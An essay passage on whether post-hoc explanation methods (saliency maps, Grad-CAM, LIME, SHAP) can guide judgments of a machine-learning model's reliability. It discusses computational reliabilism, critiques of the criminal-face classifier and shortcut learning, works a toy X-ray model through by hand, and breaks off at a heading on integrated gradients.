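# Can Post-hoc Explanations Guide Judgments of a Machine-Learning Model's Reliability?

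## What does it mean to trust a model because it is reliable?

Computational reliabilism is a view in the philosophy of science about when people may believe the output of a computer program whose workings they cannot follow. Its main proponent, the philosopher Juan M. Durán, holds that they may believe it when the program is reliable, and that tests, expert practice and open scrutiny can establish its reliability without anyone tracing how the program reached a given output. The view first concerned computer simulations and now also covers machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from fitting many adjustable numbers to examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote.

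Engineers have meanwhile built tools for explaining such models from the outside. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training, such as a heat map laid over an X-ray or a list of the symptoms that weighed most in a diagnosis. People usually offer these explanations as a substitute for seeing inside the model, but computational reliabilism is supposed to make seeing inside unnecessary. Explanations and reliabilism may still be useful to each other. Someone has to decide which tests a model must pass, and an explanation might help.

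### Opacity

Computational reliabilism responds to the problem of epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time when the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque when the person could not know them all, given human limits. Most simulations are opaque in this stronger sense, because a computer carries out far more steps, far faster, than any group of people could check. A review of Humphreys's earlier book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions another source of opacity, the lack of an explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. This is closer to the problem with a neural network, because an engineer can print every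 number in the network and still be unable to state the rule by which it distinguishes tumours from cysts.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways a person may lack knowledge of a computation. The person may lack access to its steps, perhaps because the machine discards them as it runs, or may have access but be unable to survey them, that is, to check them all in finite time. Opacity therefore depends on both the person and the computation. Someone who knows a processor's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but not every step of a large simulation. Durán and Formanek don't require a person to check every step before believing a result, since scientists would then have no right to believe most of what their computers produce.

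### Reliability in place of insight

They take their replacement from Alvin Goldman, who proposed process reliabilism in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that Goldman made the justification of a belief depend on the process that caused it. Perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs because, unlike wishful thinking and guesswork, they mostly produce true ones. Well over half of the beliefs a process produces must be true, though Goldman left the exact threshold vague. The theory suits opaque machines because it doesn't require the believer to understand the process.

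Durán and Formanek adapt Goldman's account of justification by replacing his mental process with a computer simulation. In their version, a researcher is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation. They borrow Goldman's espresso example, in which a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow.

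A well-known objection to Goldman uses an example from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, published in 1980. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day he comes to believe, for no apparent reason, that the President is in New York. Process reliabilism seems to count this belief as justified, and BonJour thought it plainly was not. A hospital that has a reliable diagnostic model, but no reason to think it reliable, is in much the same position as Norman.

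Durán and Formanek seem to deal with this by amending Goldman's theory to require that a researcher who relies on a check give reasons for thinking the check itself reliable. For instance, a simulation of how neighbourhoods segregate deserves no trust if a faulty random-number generator set its starting positions. They admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends, and this gap matters again if the check is itself an opaque program.

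The general attitude is already common outside philosophy. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people implicitly adopt reliabilism about machine learning, and that some high-stakes uses also need a moral justification, which a good record of correct outputs cannot supply.

### Two definitions and three types of indicator

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and contrasts it with what may be called the transparency view. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output when someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm did reach it that way. Durán counts post-hoc explanations as one means to transparency. His example is LIME, a method that uses a simple model to approximate how a complex model behaves near a single case. If a program diagnoses flu,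 LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

According to computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. Such a system gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time. To achieve this, its makers and users must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in accordance with a range of reliability indicators. A reliability indicator is a test result, method, expert practice or form of scrutiny that counts as a reason to think a model is reliable. Durán uses the word "system" to include the people and practices around the code. For him, a good record is not enough, because a reliable system is one that *would* usually succeed over an appropriate range of cases, including untried ones. Whether a system counts as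 reliable therefore depends heavily on which range is appropriate.

Durán sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. One is technical performance, which covers data handling, choice of architecture, error rates and validation tests. Validation tests check a model's outputs against known answers or against a prediction about how the model should behave. Bad practice also counts as evidence about reliability. Durán cites Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose makers tested its software too little to catch the bugs that led to radiation overdoses. Its error messages were cryptic, and nobody had properly trained the operators to interpret them.

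Computer-based scientific practice concerns the knowledge built into a system. BenevolentAI, a program for finding drugs, searches a graph of known relations among diseases, genes and medicines. In 2020, researchers used it to pick out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a twin program that proposes a drug from data analysis alone, with none of this biology built in. He thinks researchers should not take the twin's proposal at face value and would have to wait for clinical trials and medical knowledge to make up for what the program lacks.

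Durán uses "the social construction of reliability" to mean the debate by which a scientific community comes to accept or reject a system and its outputs, a less sceptical idea than the phrase suggests. After the announcement about baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug could block interferon, part of the body's defence against viruses, and so expose some patients to infections worse than COVID-19. The original team largely agreed and accepted conditions on when to rely on BenevolentAI's output.

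Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply the scheme to people who make predictions with an AI system's help. They make it more concrete with validation under the intended conditions of use, stress tests for foreseeable changes in the data, and "do-not-use" triggers. They add that the weight of each type of indicator depends on the setting, but neither text explains how to set the weights. Durán acknowledges that he leaves open which indicators are relevant to a given algorithm, what to do when they conflict, and in what order and with what weight to take them. He presents the chapter as groundwork, and these omissions are reasonable for groundwork, but someone testing a particular model needs answers to these questions.

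### The classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán motivates his account with a notorious case from 2016, in which two engineers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, reported that software could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang 2016) contains the original paper and their later reply to critics. They collected 1,856 photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or scars. A web-crawling program gathered the 1,126 pictures of non-criminals. The 730 pictures of criminals came from the police. Of these, 330 were published notices of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 in confidence. Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, converted it to greyscale, evened out the tones and trained four kinds of classifier on the results. A convolutional neural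 network, the standard type for images at the time, performed best.

They measured its performance by held-out testing, in which developers set aside part of the data, train the model on the rest and count its errors on the part set aside. Their version, ten-fold cross-validation, divides the data into ten parts and uses each part once as the test set. The network labelled 89.51% of the photographs correctly, whereas calling every man a non-criminal would have scored about 61%. They also reported an "area under the curve" of 0.9540, which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen criminal's photograph higher than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. Durán mistakenly takes this figure to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but his argument does not depend on that reading.

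Wu and Zhang then tested their own result by assigning the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" to the same photographs at random and training again. Accuracy fell to 48%, so they concluded that the original score did not come from overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise quirks of its training examples.

The check can't rule out memorisation or show what the network detected. When the labels are random, the training photographs give no information about the held-out labels, so even a network that had memorised the whole training set would score about 50%. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including the faces, their expressions and the pictures' sources, so a network that somehow detected criminality and one that merely detected police photographs would both have dropped to chance.

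Wu and Zhang also checked whether the network was using the faint traces that different cameras leave in an image. They added enough noise to mask the traces, and the network still scored 76.88%. This is some evidence against the camera explanation, but it has little bearing on differences that survive a bit of noise, such as the set of a man's mouth.

Durán grants that by most algorithmic standards these results favour the network, but denies that they justify believing it. He points out that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted well while getting the motion of the planets wrong, and that developers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting data and tuning settings. His main objection is that the categories "criminal" and "non-criminal" were unconnected to any work on crime in criminology, psychology or law, so the network failed as computer-based scientific practice regardless of its technical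 performance.

He also uses the case against the transparency view, arguing that Wu and Zhang appealed to the network's own inner functions to vouch for its outputs, which would be circular. This part of the argument is hard to accept, because an accuracy figure comes from comparing outputs with labels, which doesn't require looking inside the network. Under Durán's own classification, accuracy is an indicator of technical performance, so the test that failed here was a test of reliability.

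### What the critics saw in the photographs

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who taught a course on misleading uses of data, examined where the pictures came from in their Calling Bullshit case study, *Criminal machine learning*. The non-criminals' photographs had appeared on websites, where people or their employers pick a flattering shot. The criminals' were identity photographs that nobody had chosen to make the sitter look good. Bergstrom and West added that the "criminals" were convicted men, so any real signal in the faces might relate to what makes courts convict.

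Bergstrom and West then turned to the facial differences that Wu and Zhang had reported. A separate feature-selection method had picked out the regions around the mouth and the inner corners of the eyes in the photographs. On average, the criminals had a more curved upper lip and a narrower angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. Bergstrom and West proposed that the software was largely separating men who smiled faintly from men who did not, and the few sample pictures and composite faces in the paper seemed to them to show this difference.

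Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling, though not for fainter expressions, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites, only somewhat more relaxed faces. They conceded that they had not controlled for social class and guessed that accuracy would fall if they did. Bergstrom and West had only six of the original photographs, so the smile explanation remains a good guess, but Wu and Zhang themselves describe the difference in sources.

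In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) showed that a classifier can score highly by picking up differences between image sources. They took 1,721 police mugshots from one public collection and 1,721 ordinary faces from another, labelled them "criminal" and "non-criminal", and trained a simple classifier on 60% of the images. It scored 95.86% on the remaining 40%. They then gave it 689 faces from a third collection, in which hardly anyone was likely to have a conviction, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. This classifier was not Wu and Zhang's network, so the experiment does not prove what that network used, but it does prove that a score as high as theirs requires no connection with crime.

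A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not under the conditions of use. Bowyer and colleagues give a toy example in which every criminal in the training pictures wears a black hat and everyone else wears a white one. A classifier could reach 100% accuracy using only hat colour. Testing it on held-out pictures would not expose the shortcut, because hat colour follows the same pattern in those pictures.

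Trouble starts when the data change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data on which people use it, and the third collection of faces is a plain instance. Wu and Zhang's reply to their critics contains a quieter one. About 39% of the men in their sample were criminals, against a crime rate in China that they put at 0.36%. Taking 0.89 as the chance that the network flags a criminal and 0.07 as the chance that it flags anyone else, they worked out how likely a flagged man in the general population would be to be a criminal:

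$$\frac{0.89 \times 0.0036}{0.89 \times 0.0036 + 0.07 \times 0.9964} \approx 0.044$$

So even if the network had measured something real, more than 95 of every 100 men it flagged would have been innocent. Wu and Zhang presented this calculation to calm fears about their work and said they opposed putting it to any practical use.

A reliability claim therefore needs applicability limits, the range of inputs, populations and conditions within which someone has established that the model is reliable. Durán allows that a system may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or came close to, the judgment of local doctors. Hospitals there discovered these limits by trying the program and comparing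 its recommendations with their doctors' judgments.

Bergstrom and West remark that they never had to examine the algorithm, which reliabilists can count in their favor. They suspected the pictures because they knew how people choose photographs of themselves, and the reported lip and mouth measurements sharpened that suspicion. Wu and Zhang suspected the cameras instead and ran a reasonable test. Durán's three types of indicator cover both tests but do not rank them, so a tester still needs some way to decide which indicators matter for a given model. Everyday knowledge may not be enough for a model that processes retinal scans or protein sequences, and some critics of Durán argue that choosing the tests then requires insight into the model itself.

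## Does choosing the tests require insight into the model?

Someone can have insight into a model without being able to follow its calculations. For example, a doctor might learn that a skin-cancer model responds to a mole's colour and ignores its outline, which would suggest a test such as photographing the same moles under different lamps. Critics of computational reliabilism think testers need at least this much insight, because otherwise they can't tell an informative test from an easy one. Its defenders think that a fair sample of cases and a good knowledge of the subject are usually enough.

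### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a hospital picks 3,000 of its patients at random, runs a diagnostic model on each of them and finds no errors. If the model's true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

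The hospital's staff can therefore be 95% confident that the model errs in less than about 0.1% of cases, even if they know nothing about how it works.

*Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan, 2024) sets out the conditions for guarantees of this type. Testers must draw the cases at random from some population, and nobody may have used those cases to choose or adjust the model. Strictly, a test set can therefore be used only once. The guarantee also covers only the population the testers sampled. If the cases came from one hospital, a hospital in another city has to test again or argue that the difference doesn't matter, and so does the first hospital if it buys a new scanner.

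The figure is also an average. If 1% of the patients have a rare blood disorder, the sample will contain about 30 of them, and finding no errors among them would only put the group's error rate below about 10%. A model that misdiagnosed one in twenty of these patients, and nobody else, would still get a perfect score about a fifth of the time. More testing would expose the fault, but testers would find it much sooner if they thought to examine patients with the disorder separately.

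Nobody can examine every group separately. Take twenty yes/no attributes, such as whether the patient smokes or has diabetes. For each attribute, the definition of a subgroup can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore the matter. That makes $3^{20}$ combinations. One of them ignores all twenty attributes and so includes everybody, which leaves

$$3^{20} - 1 = 3{,}486{,}784{,}400$$

subgroups, or about 3.5 billion. This makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, since many of the subgroups will be empty and only 760 of them involve exactly two attributes. A computer can go through 760 groups quickly. But a fault that depends on five or six attributes at once could easily escape, and so could one that depends on something nobody recorded.

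D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identified a different weakness of ordinary held-out testing. As Duede (2022) summarises it in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, training can produce many models that score equally well on the test data, and developers often treat these models as equivalent, yet they can behave very differently in use. For example, two networks might identify birds equally well in photographs from one nature reserve, although one uses plumage and the other partly uses the foliage behind the bird. Their scores would differ in a reserve with different trees.

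Duede adds that in many fields extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve, so even a large test set may contain few of the unusual cases a model will be used on. He thinks opacity makes bad models hard to weed out, because scientists can't see which models have learned patterns that will hold elsewhere.

I think underspecification is the best evidence that testers need some insight into the model. A naturalist who knew everything about the birds, the trees and the photographs could list plumage and foliage as patterns a network might use, but would not know which one this network used.

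### Assumptions that data cannot settle

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that collecting more data would not solve the problem. He distinguishes statistical errors, which follow a known distribution, from systematic errors, which are all the others, such as those caused by a distorted instrument, a lopsided selection of data, or a model that misdescribes its subject. Estimating systematic errors requires assumptions that no data can fully justify, because infinitely many models fit any set of observations and disagree about the next one. Physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before discovering that the laws do not always hold.

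Scorzato accepts that all of this applies to ordinary science too, but he thinks the problem is worse for deep neural networks because nobody can say where they apply. Scientists usually build a traditional model from a few measurable features, so they can state where it applies and withhold a prediction when a measurement falls outside that range. A deep network forms its own features during training, and its developers know little about them, so they practically never state its range in measurable terms. Without a stated range, they would have to test the network on every possible phenomenon, including ones unrelated to its purpose.

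The network's own confidence score is no substitute. Classifiers can assign more than 99% confidence to a wrong answer when someone has altered an image too slightly for a person to notice. Overconfidence also tends to increase as inputs get further from the training data, where a warning would be most useful.

Scorzato concludes that any plausible assessment of reliability requires interpretability. He argues that people who can't review a model's assumptions can hardly say what they are assessing. I find his point about range convincing, but this conclusion goes too far. The hospital with 3,000 patients knew it was assessing the reliability of the answers that one fixed program gives about patients like its own.

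His conclusion also gives only limited support to post-hoc explanations. He uses "interpretability" to mean something close to simplicity, which depends on how many assumptions a person would need to reproduce the model's outputs. A heat map made after training does not make the network any simpler. If his argument works, it mainly favours models built on a limited set of defined features, such as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to give a probability. He says such models have a clear range of application.

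Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make a more modest complaint. They acknowledge the argument that extensive testing makes a model's detailed workings partly irrelevant, but find it unclear how anyone should judge when the evidence is sufficient and sufficiently diverse. For a single population, the calculation above gives a fair answer about sufficiency, but no similar formula exists for diversity. If thirty clinics all use the same brand of camera, and the model responds to the camera, testing on cases from all thirty adds little to testing on cases from one. A tester therefore needs some idea of what the model responds to in order to judge whether a set of tests is diverse in the way that matters.

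### Reasons for trusting the tests

Another argument for requiring insight starts from computational reliabilism's own rules. Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for thinking that their checks are reliable, and they connect this requirement with the JJ-principle, which holds that a method yields justified belief only if the method is itself justified. They apply the principle to the methods used to check the simulation but not to the simulation itself, so nobody has to justify its individual steps.

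Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out how far this departs from process reliabilism, in which justification is external because it requires the process to be reliable but doesn't require the believer to know that it is. A person who must give reasons needs internal justification, which draws on what that person can know. Schmidt and Blatt think the change is right for a theory meant to guide action, since someone deciding whether to use a system can judge its reliability only from what they know.

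Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a robot from the German research project KIARA, which maps radiation for police officers searching a suspected bomb laboratory. Its designers made the map for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead an officer in a contaminated laboratory where the source is not solid. With the same robot, an officer who knows this can use the map reliably, while one who doesn't may walk into danger. They conclude that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together, and that the required level rises with the moral stakes.

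Most officers cannot discover such limits themselves, so they have to rely on independent certifiers. The certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a document that describes the system's main components, how they interact, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt adopt the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's idea that an assessor needs some notion "of the sources and the nature of possible errors", and they infer that computational reliabilism requires some transparency.

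Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three objections. He questions how the properties that are supposed to make a system reliable can justify beliefs about its results. He also argues that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability, and that opacity about errors is a problem in its own right. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a complaint that fits the last objection, saying that when deep learning goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a change in the environment.

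These arguments show that reasons are needed, but the reasons need not concern the inside of the model. "Internal" justification is internal to the believer's knowledge, and a believer can know the mathematics of random sampling. A hospital that cites this mathematics in support of its 3,000 cases has given a reason for trusting the test, and so seems to have met the demand of the JJ-principle. A construction model does contain information about the system, but mostly about how people built it. Certifiers could learn from it that the map's designers had solid sources in mind, but not that a network had picked up a shortcut in training without the developers noticing.

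### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, whose definition of epistemic opacity started much of this debate, objected to reliabilism in a 2020 talk because it counts errors without considering how serious they are. He was concerned with what he called statistically insignificant but serious errors. For example, a face-recognition program might identify the right suspect in many cases and then wrongly identify an innocent person, which would hardly change its error rate. Humphreys held that a single mistake of this kind can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

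Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes the objection seriously and adds a real example. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds into a flight in 1996 after its guidance software failed to convert a 64-bit number for the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit one, which was too small to hold the value. Engineers had reused the software module from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path. Judged by its record before the failure, the software was reliable.

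Durán answers Humphreys by tracing serious errors to reliability indicators that are inadequate, incorrect or missing. An inadequate indicator supports reliability only under certain conditions. For example, a face recognition program that works well on bare faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or engineers improve the program, but they need not conclude that it was never reliable.

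His example of an incorrect indicator is the accuracy score of Wu and Zhang's criminal-face network. For this case he proposes an "anti-defeat clause", under which a person may keep relying on an indicator unless a better available one would overturn the resulting belief. Criminology offers better indicators than the curve of a man's mouth, so anyone who knows of them must stop relying on the old one.

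Durán's example of missing indicators is NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. He wants scientific and social scrutiny to catch such cases, for instance by having physicians check a patient's history before acting on an alarming score.

He also wants to excuse errors caused by bad luck, such as a one-off computing glitch. His test is to run the program again under similar conditions and treat a serious error as systematic if it recurs. But a trained neural network normally gives the same output for the same input, so almost all of its errors would recur and count as systematic, including those a reliabilist would like to tolerate.

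The larger difficulty is that Durán mostly explains how people should adjust their trust after they discover a failure or learn that conditions have changed. His anti-defeat clause covers only the indicators already available to a person, and he concedes that a missing indicator involves a form of ignorance. These rules give little direction to a tester who wants to find the next serious error before it happens.

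Still, none of his examples required insight into a trained model. Anyone who thought about masks could see that they might make face recognition fail. A pharmacist or a vet might have warned the makers of NarxCare about the pets. The Ariane engineers could have compared the module's code with the new flight path.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, mentions a case in which everyday knowledge would have helped less. Tesla's driving software identified the full moon as an amber traffic light and slowed cars down in the middle of the highway. Few people would have made it a priority to test for this mistake, obvious as it looks in hindsight. Buijsman says that people generally discover such mistakes only through extensive testing, because they don't understand the systems well enough to foresee them. An engineer who had known that the software responded to any yellowish disc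 above the road might have thought to test it with the moon.

### How far testers can get without insight

Random sampling has a major advantage over guesswork because the tester doesn't need a hypothesis. If a low full moon appears on a certain fraction of night drives, it will appear in roughly the same fraction of a random sample of those drives, even if nobody thought about the moon or recorded it.

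But this testing can require many cases. To show with the same confidence that a model errs less than once in a million cases, a tester would need about three million cases without an error. Companies may be able to test driving software on that many cases by using recorded drives, but testers could not collect that many for a disease that doctors can confirm only by surgery.

Knowledge of the subject and the data can make it easier to choose the tests, as it did for Bergstrom and West with the criminal-face photographs. Tests for discrimination are often even easier to choose, because the law names many of the groups to compare. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people can detect bias by comparing a system's outcomes across groups, without any explanation of how the system reached them.

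The best-known argument against requiring insight into a model comes from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, compares opaque models with treatments that doctors use without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Clinical trials had shown that such drugs help. London argues that where people know little about the underlying causes, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can harm patients, because a less accurate model misses more diseases or sends more people for needless tests.

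The comparison holds in one respect, since a drug trial and the hospital's sample both measure what happens in a population without requiring a theory of why. But a drug acts on the patient's body, whereas a diagnostic model acts on a record of the patient, which can change when the patient doesn't. For example, a model that reads photographs may work differently if the clinic changes its camera, which would have no effect on how aspirin works.

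Drug developers also have more insight than the comparison suggests. They may not know why a drug works, but they usually find out which liver enzymes break it down. They could not test the drug with every other medicine on the market, so they use this partial knowledge of the mechanism to choose which ones to test. Post-hoc explanations would be valuable if they could help people choose tests for a machine-learning model in the same way.

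A long record of success in actual use is further evidence of reliability, since it includes conditions that no tester arranged. Duede doubts that the general record of deep learning tells scientists much about a particular model, partly because the many failed attempts to train models go unseen. He also denies that a model's accuracy on unseen data is enough to justify trusting it. Scientists trust a thermometer because they understand the physical process that drives it, and they trust an expert because the expert can give reasons that others can examine. Duede argues that they cannot trust a deep network on either ground.

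Duede nevertheless thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, though philosophers have yet to work out why. He regards explanation methods as a young but promising part of the answer. He warns, however, that existing methods describe how a model responds near particular inputs and do not reveal general rules. He also holds that opacity does not matter when someone can check the output independently. If a program proposes a new material and a laboratory then makes it and measures it, the measurement justifies the belief. Scorzato agrees, but points out that independent checks are impractical for some safety systems that must act in real time. Checking a program's suggestions also does not show how much it missed.

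Grote and colleagues raise the possibility that concern with how a model works internally is a "red herring". If testers validate the model on data that represent the conditions of use, and put good safeguards around it, they may not need transparency, and explanations would be at most an extra check on plausibility. This argument depends heavily on meeting both conditions. Grote and colleagues describe the search for models that are robust to distribution shift as trial and error, in which researchers combine knowledge of the field, tests on outside data, explanation methods and repeated retraining. They also suspect that computational reliabilism presupposes some of what it is meant to provide, because it relies on settled expert standards that new models tend to disrupt.

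A tester can judge a model's reliability without insight into the model if they can sample the cases it will be used on, confirm the right answers and tolerate a known rate of error. On balance, then, the critics are wrong if they mean that every judgment of reliability requires such insight. Their case is much stronger for errors too rare to appear in the sample and for conditions that nobody has sampled. The tester then has to choose what to test, and knowledge of the subject tends to suggest too many candidates without showing which ones this particular model is sensitive to.

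### Three jobs for insight

The least demanding use of an explanation is to suggest what the model might depend on. Suppose something draws a tester's attention to the lighting in the photographs that a skin-cancer model gets right. The tester can photograph some moles again under another lamp and see whether the model's answers change. The hint may expose a fault that nobody suspected, and if it is wrong, the tester has wasted only one test. Even a method that often misdescribes the model could therefore be useful for choosing tests.

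Insight into the model could also help testers decide which dependences to test first. An experienced dermatologist may already be able to list fifty things that could cause the model to make errors, including skin tone, body hair, the patient's age and the make of the camera. With money for only five tests, the dermatologist needs to know which of the fifty most affect this model's answers. Mistakes are more harmful when a method is used this way, because a dangerous dependence wrongly ranked near the bottom will go untested, and the tester may be fully confident in skipping it.

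Predicting where the model will fail is even harder. A clinic wants to know the model's limits before using it on new patients, so it needs information about kinds of photographs that no one has examined yet. A clinic that knows the model relies on colour still does not know how yellow a lamp can be before the model starts to classify harmless moles as cancers. To find that point, someone must either keep changing the lamp until the model makes errors or understand the model well enough to work it out in advance.

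## What do saliency maps, feature attributions and surrogate models report?

A post-hoc explanation usually measures something narrow, such as how much a model's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Different methods measure different things, and two runs of the same method can too if their settings differ. A tester has to know what an explanation measures before using it to choose a test.

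A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually an image, that a model's output is supposedly sensitive to. A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides a model's output among its input features. A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one, on all inputs or only near one input.

The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017, and medical researchers still rely on them. Of the 36 studies in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, about 21 used SHAP, about 12 used Grad-CAM and about 11 used LIME, and many used more than one. The choice depends mostly on the type of data. According to *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 review, researchers mainly use Grad-CAM for images, and SHAP and LIME for tables of patient data. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, a 2026 review, 21 of the 32 studies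 of three-dimensional scans used Grad-CAM or a closely related method, and only two used SHAP. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list much the same methods for images and tables, but consider attribution for large language models largely unsolved.

### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray using only two yes/no features. $L$ is 1 if the lung contains an opacity, a pale patch that can be a sign of infection, and 0 otherwise. $T$ is 1 if the scanner has printed a tag in the corner of the image, and 0 otherwise. The output is

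$$f = 0.1 + 0.3L + 0.4T + 0.1LT$$

The last term is an interaction, which adds 0.1 only when both features are present. There are four possible images:

| Image | $L$ | $T$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lung, no tag | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Opacity only | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Tag only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Opacity and tag | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

If a hospital treats a score of 0.5 or more as positive, the model flags a healthy patient whose scan has a tag and misses an opacity on a scan without one. The tag is a shortcut that a model might learn if, for example, the portable scanner that printed the tags in the training data was used mostly for the sickest patients.

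This formula is short enough to understand without an explanation method, so we can use it to check what each method reports. The image to explain has both an opacity and a tag, so the formula's output is 0.9.

### Saliency maps

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to rank the pixels of an image by their influence. Near a given image $I_0$, they approximated the network's score $S_c$ for a class $c$ by a linear formula:

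$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T}I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $w$ contains one gradient for each pixel (the superscript $T$ denotes a transpose, not the tag). A single backward pass through the network computes all the gradients, using the same procedure that computes gradients during training. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each gradient. For a colour image, it shows the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels.

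The map therefore shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. Applying this to the X-ray model means pretending that $L$ and $T$ can vary slightly. At the image with both features, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial L} = 0.3 + 0.1T = 0.4, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial T} = 0.4 + 0.1L = 0.5$$

so the map would be brighter at the tag than at the lung. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to coincide with the object that the label names. Here the brightest ones would not, which would be a good reason to test the tag.

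In this model the gradients happen to equal the drop in output from removing a feature completely, because the output changes linearly with each feature when the other is held fixed. Saliency maps don't generally measure the effect of removal. Sarpong and Commey use the curve $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply and then levels off. If $x$ were the brightness of a tag, the gradient at full brightness ($x = 1$) would be only about 0.03, but removing the tag would lower the output by about 0.99. The map would be nearly dark at the feature responsible for almost the entire score. Without the gradient's sign, the map also can't distinguish a tag that raises the score from one that lowers it.

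Grad-CAM applies gradients to a late stage of the network instead of to the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, which consists of many channels. Each channel is a coarse grid of numbers recording where in the image some pattern occurs. The method first gives channel $k$ a weight by averaging the gradients of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of the channel's grid $A^k$. It then adds up the grids according to their weights and sets any negative totals to zero:

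$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad H^c = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The grid $H^c$ had 14 × 14 cells in two networks that were popular at the time. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and overlays it as a heat map.

Suppose one channel of the X-ray network has a 1 in the cell over the opacity and another has a 1 in the cell over the tag, with zeros everywhere else, and the network sums each grid to get $L$ and $T$. The channels' weights are then 0.4 and 0.5, so the heat map has a patch of 0.4 over the lung and a slightly hotter patch of 0.5 in the corner.

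Such a map shows where the image contains patterns that tend to raise the score for one class, but not what those patterns are. A hot corner could mean that the network responds to the letters on the tag, to the tag's brightness or to the patient's shoulder underneath it, and each possibility needs a different test. Averaging also loses information about where a pattern matters. If a bright edge raises the score inside the lung and lowers it outside, the two effects may cancel in the channel's weight.

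More worryingly for a tester, setting negative totals to zero would hide any sign on the map of a tag that lowered the pneumonia score, even though such a tag could cause the model to miss sick patients. The tester would have to think of making a second map for the answer "no pneumonia" to find it.

### Integrated gradients

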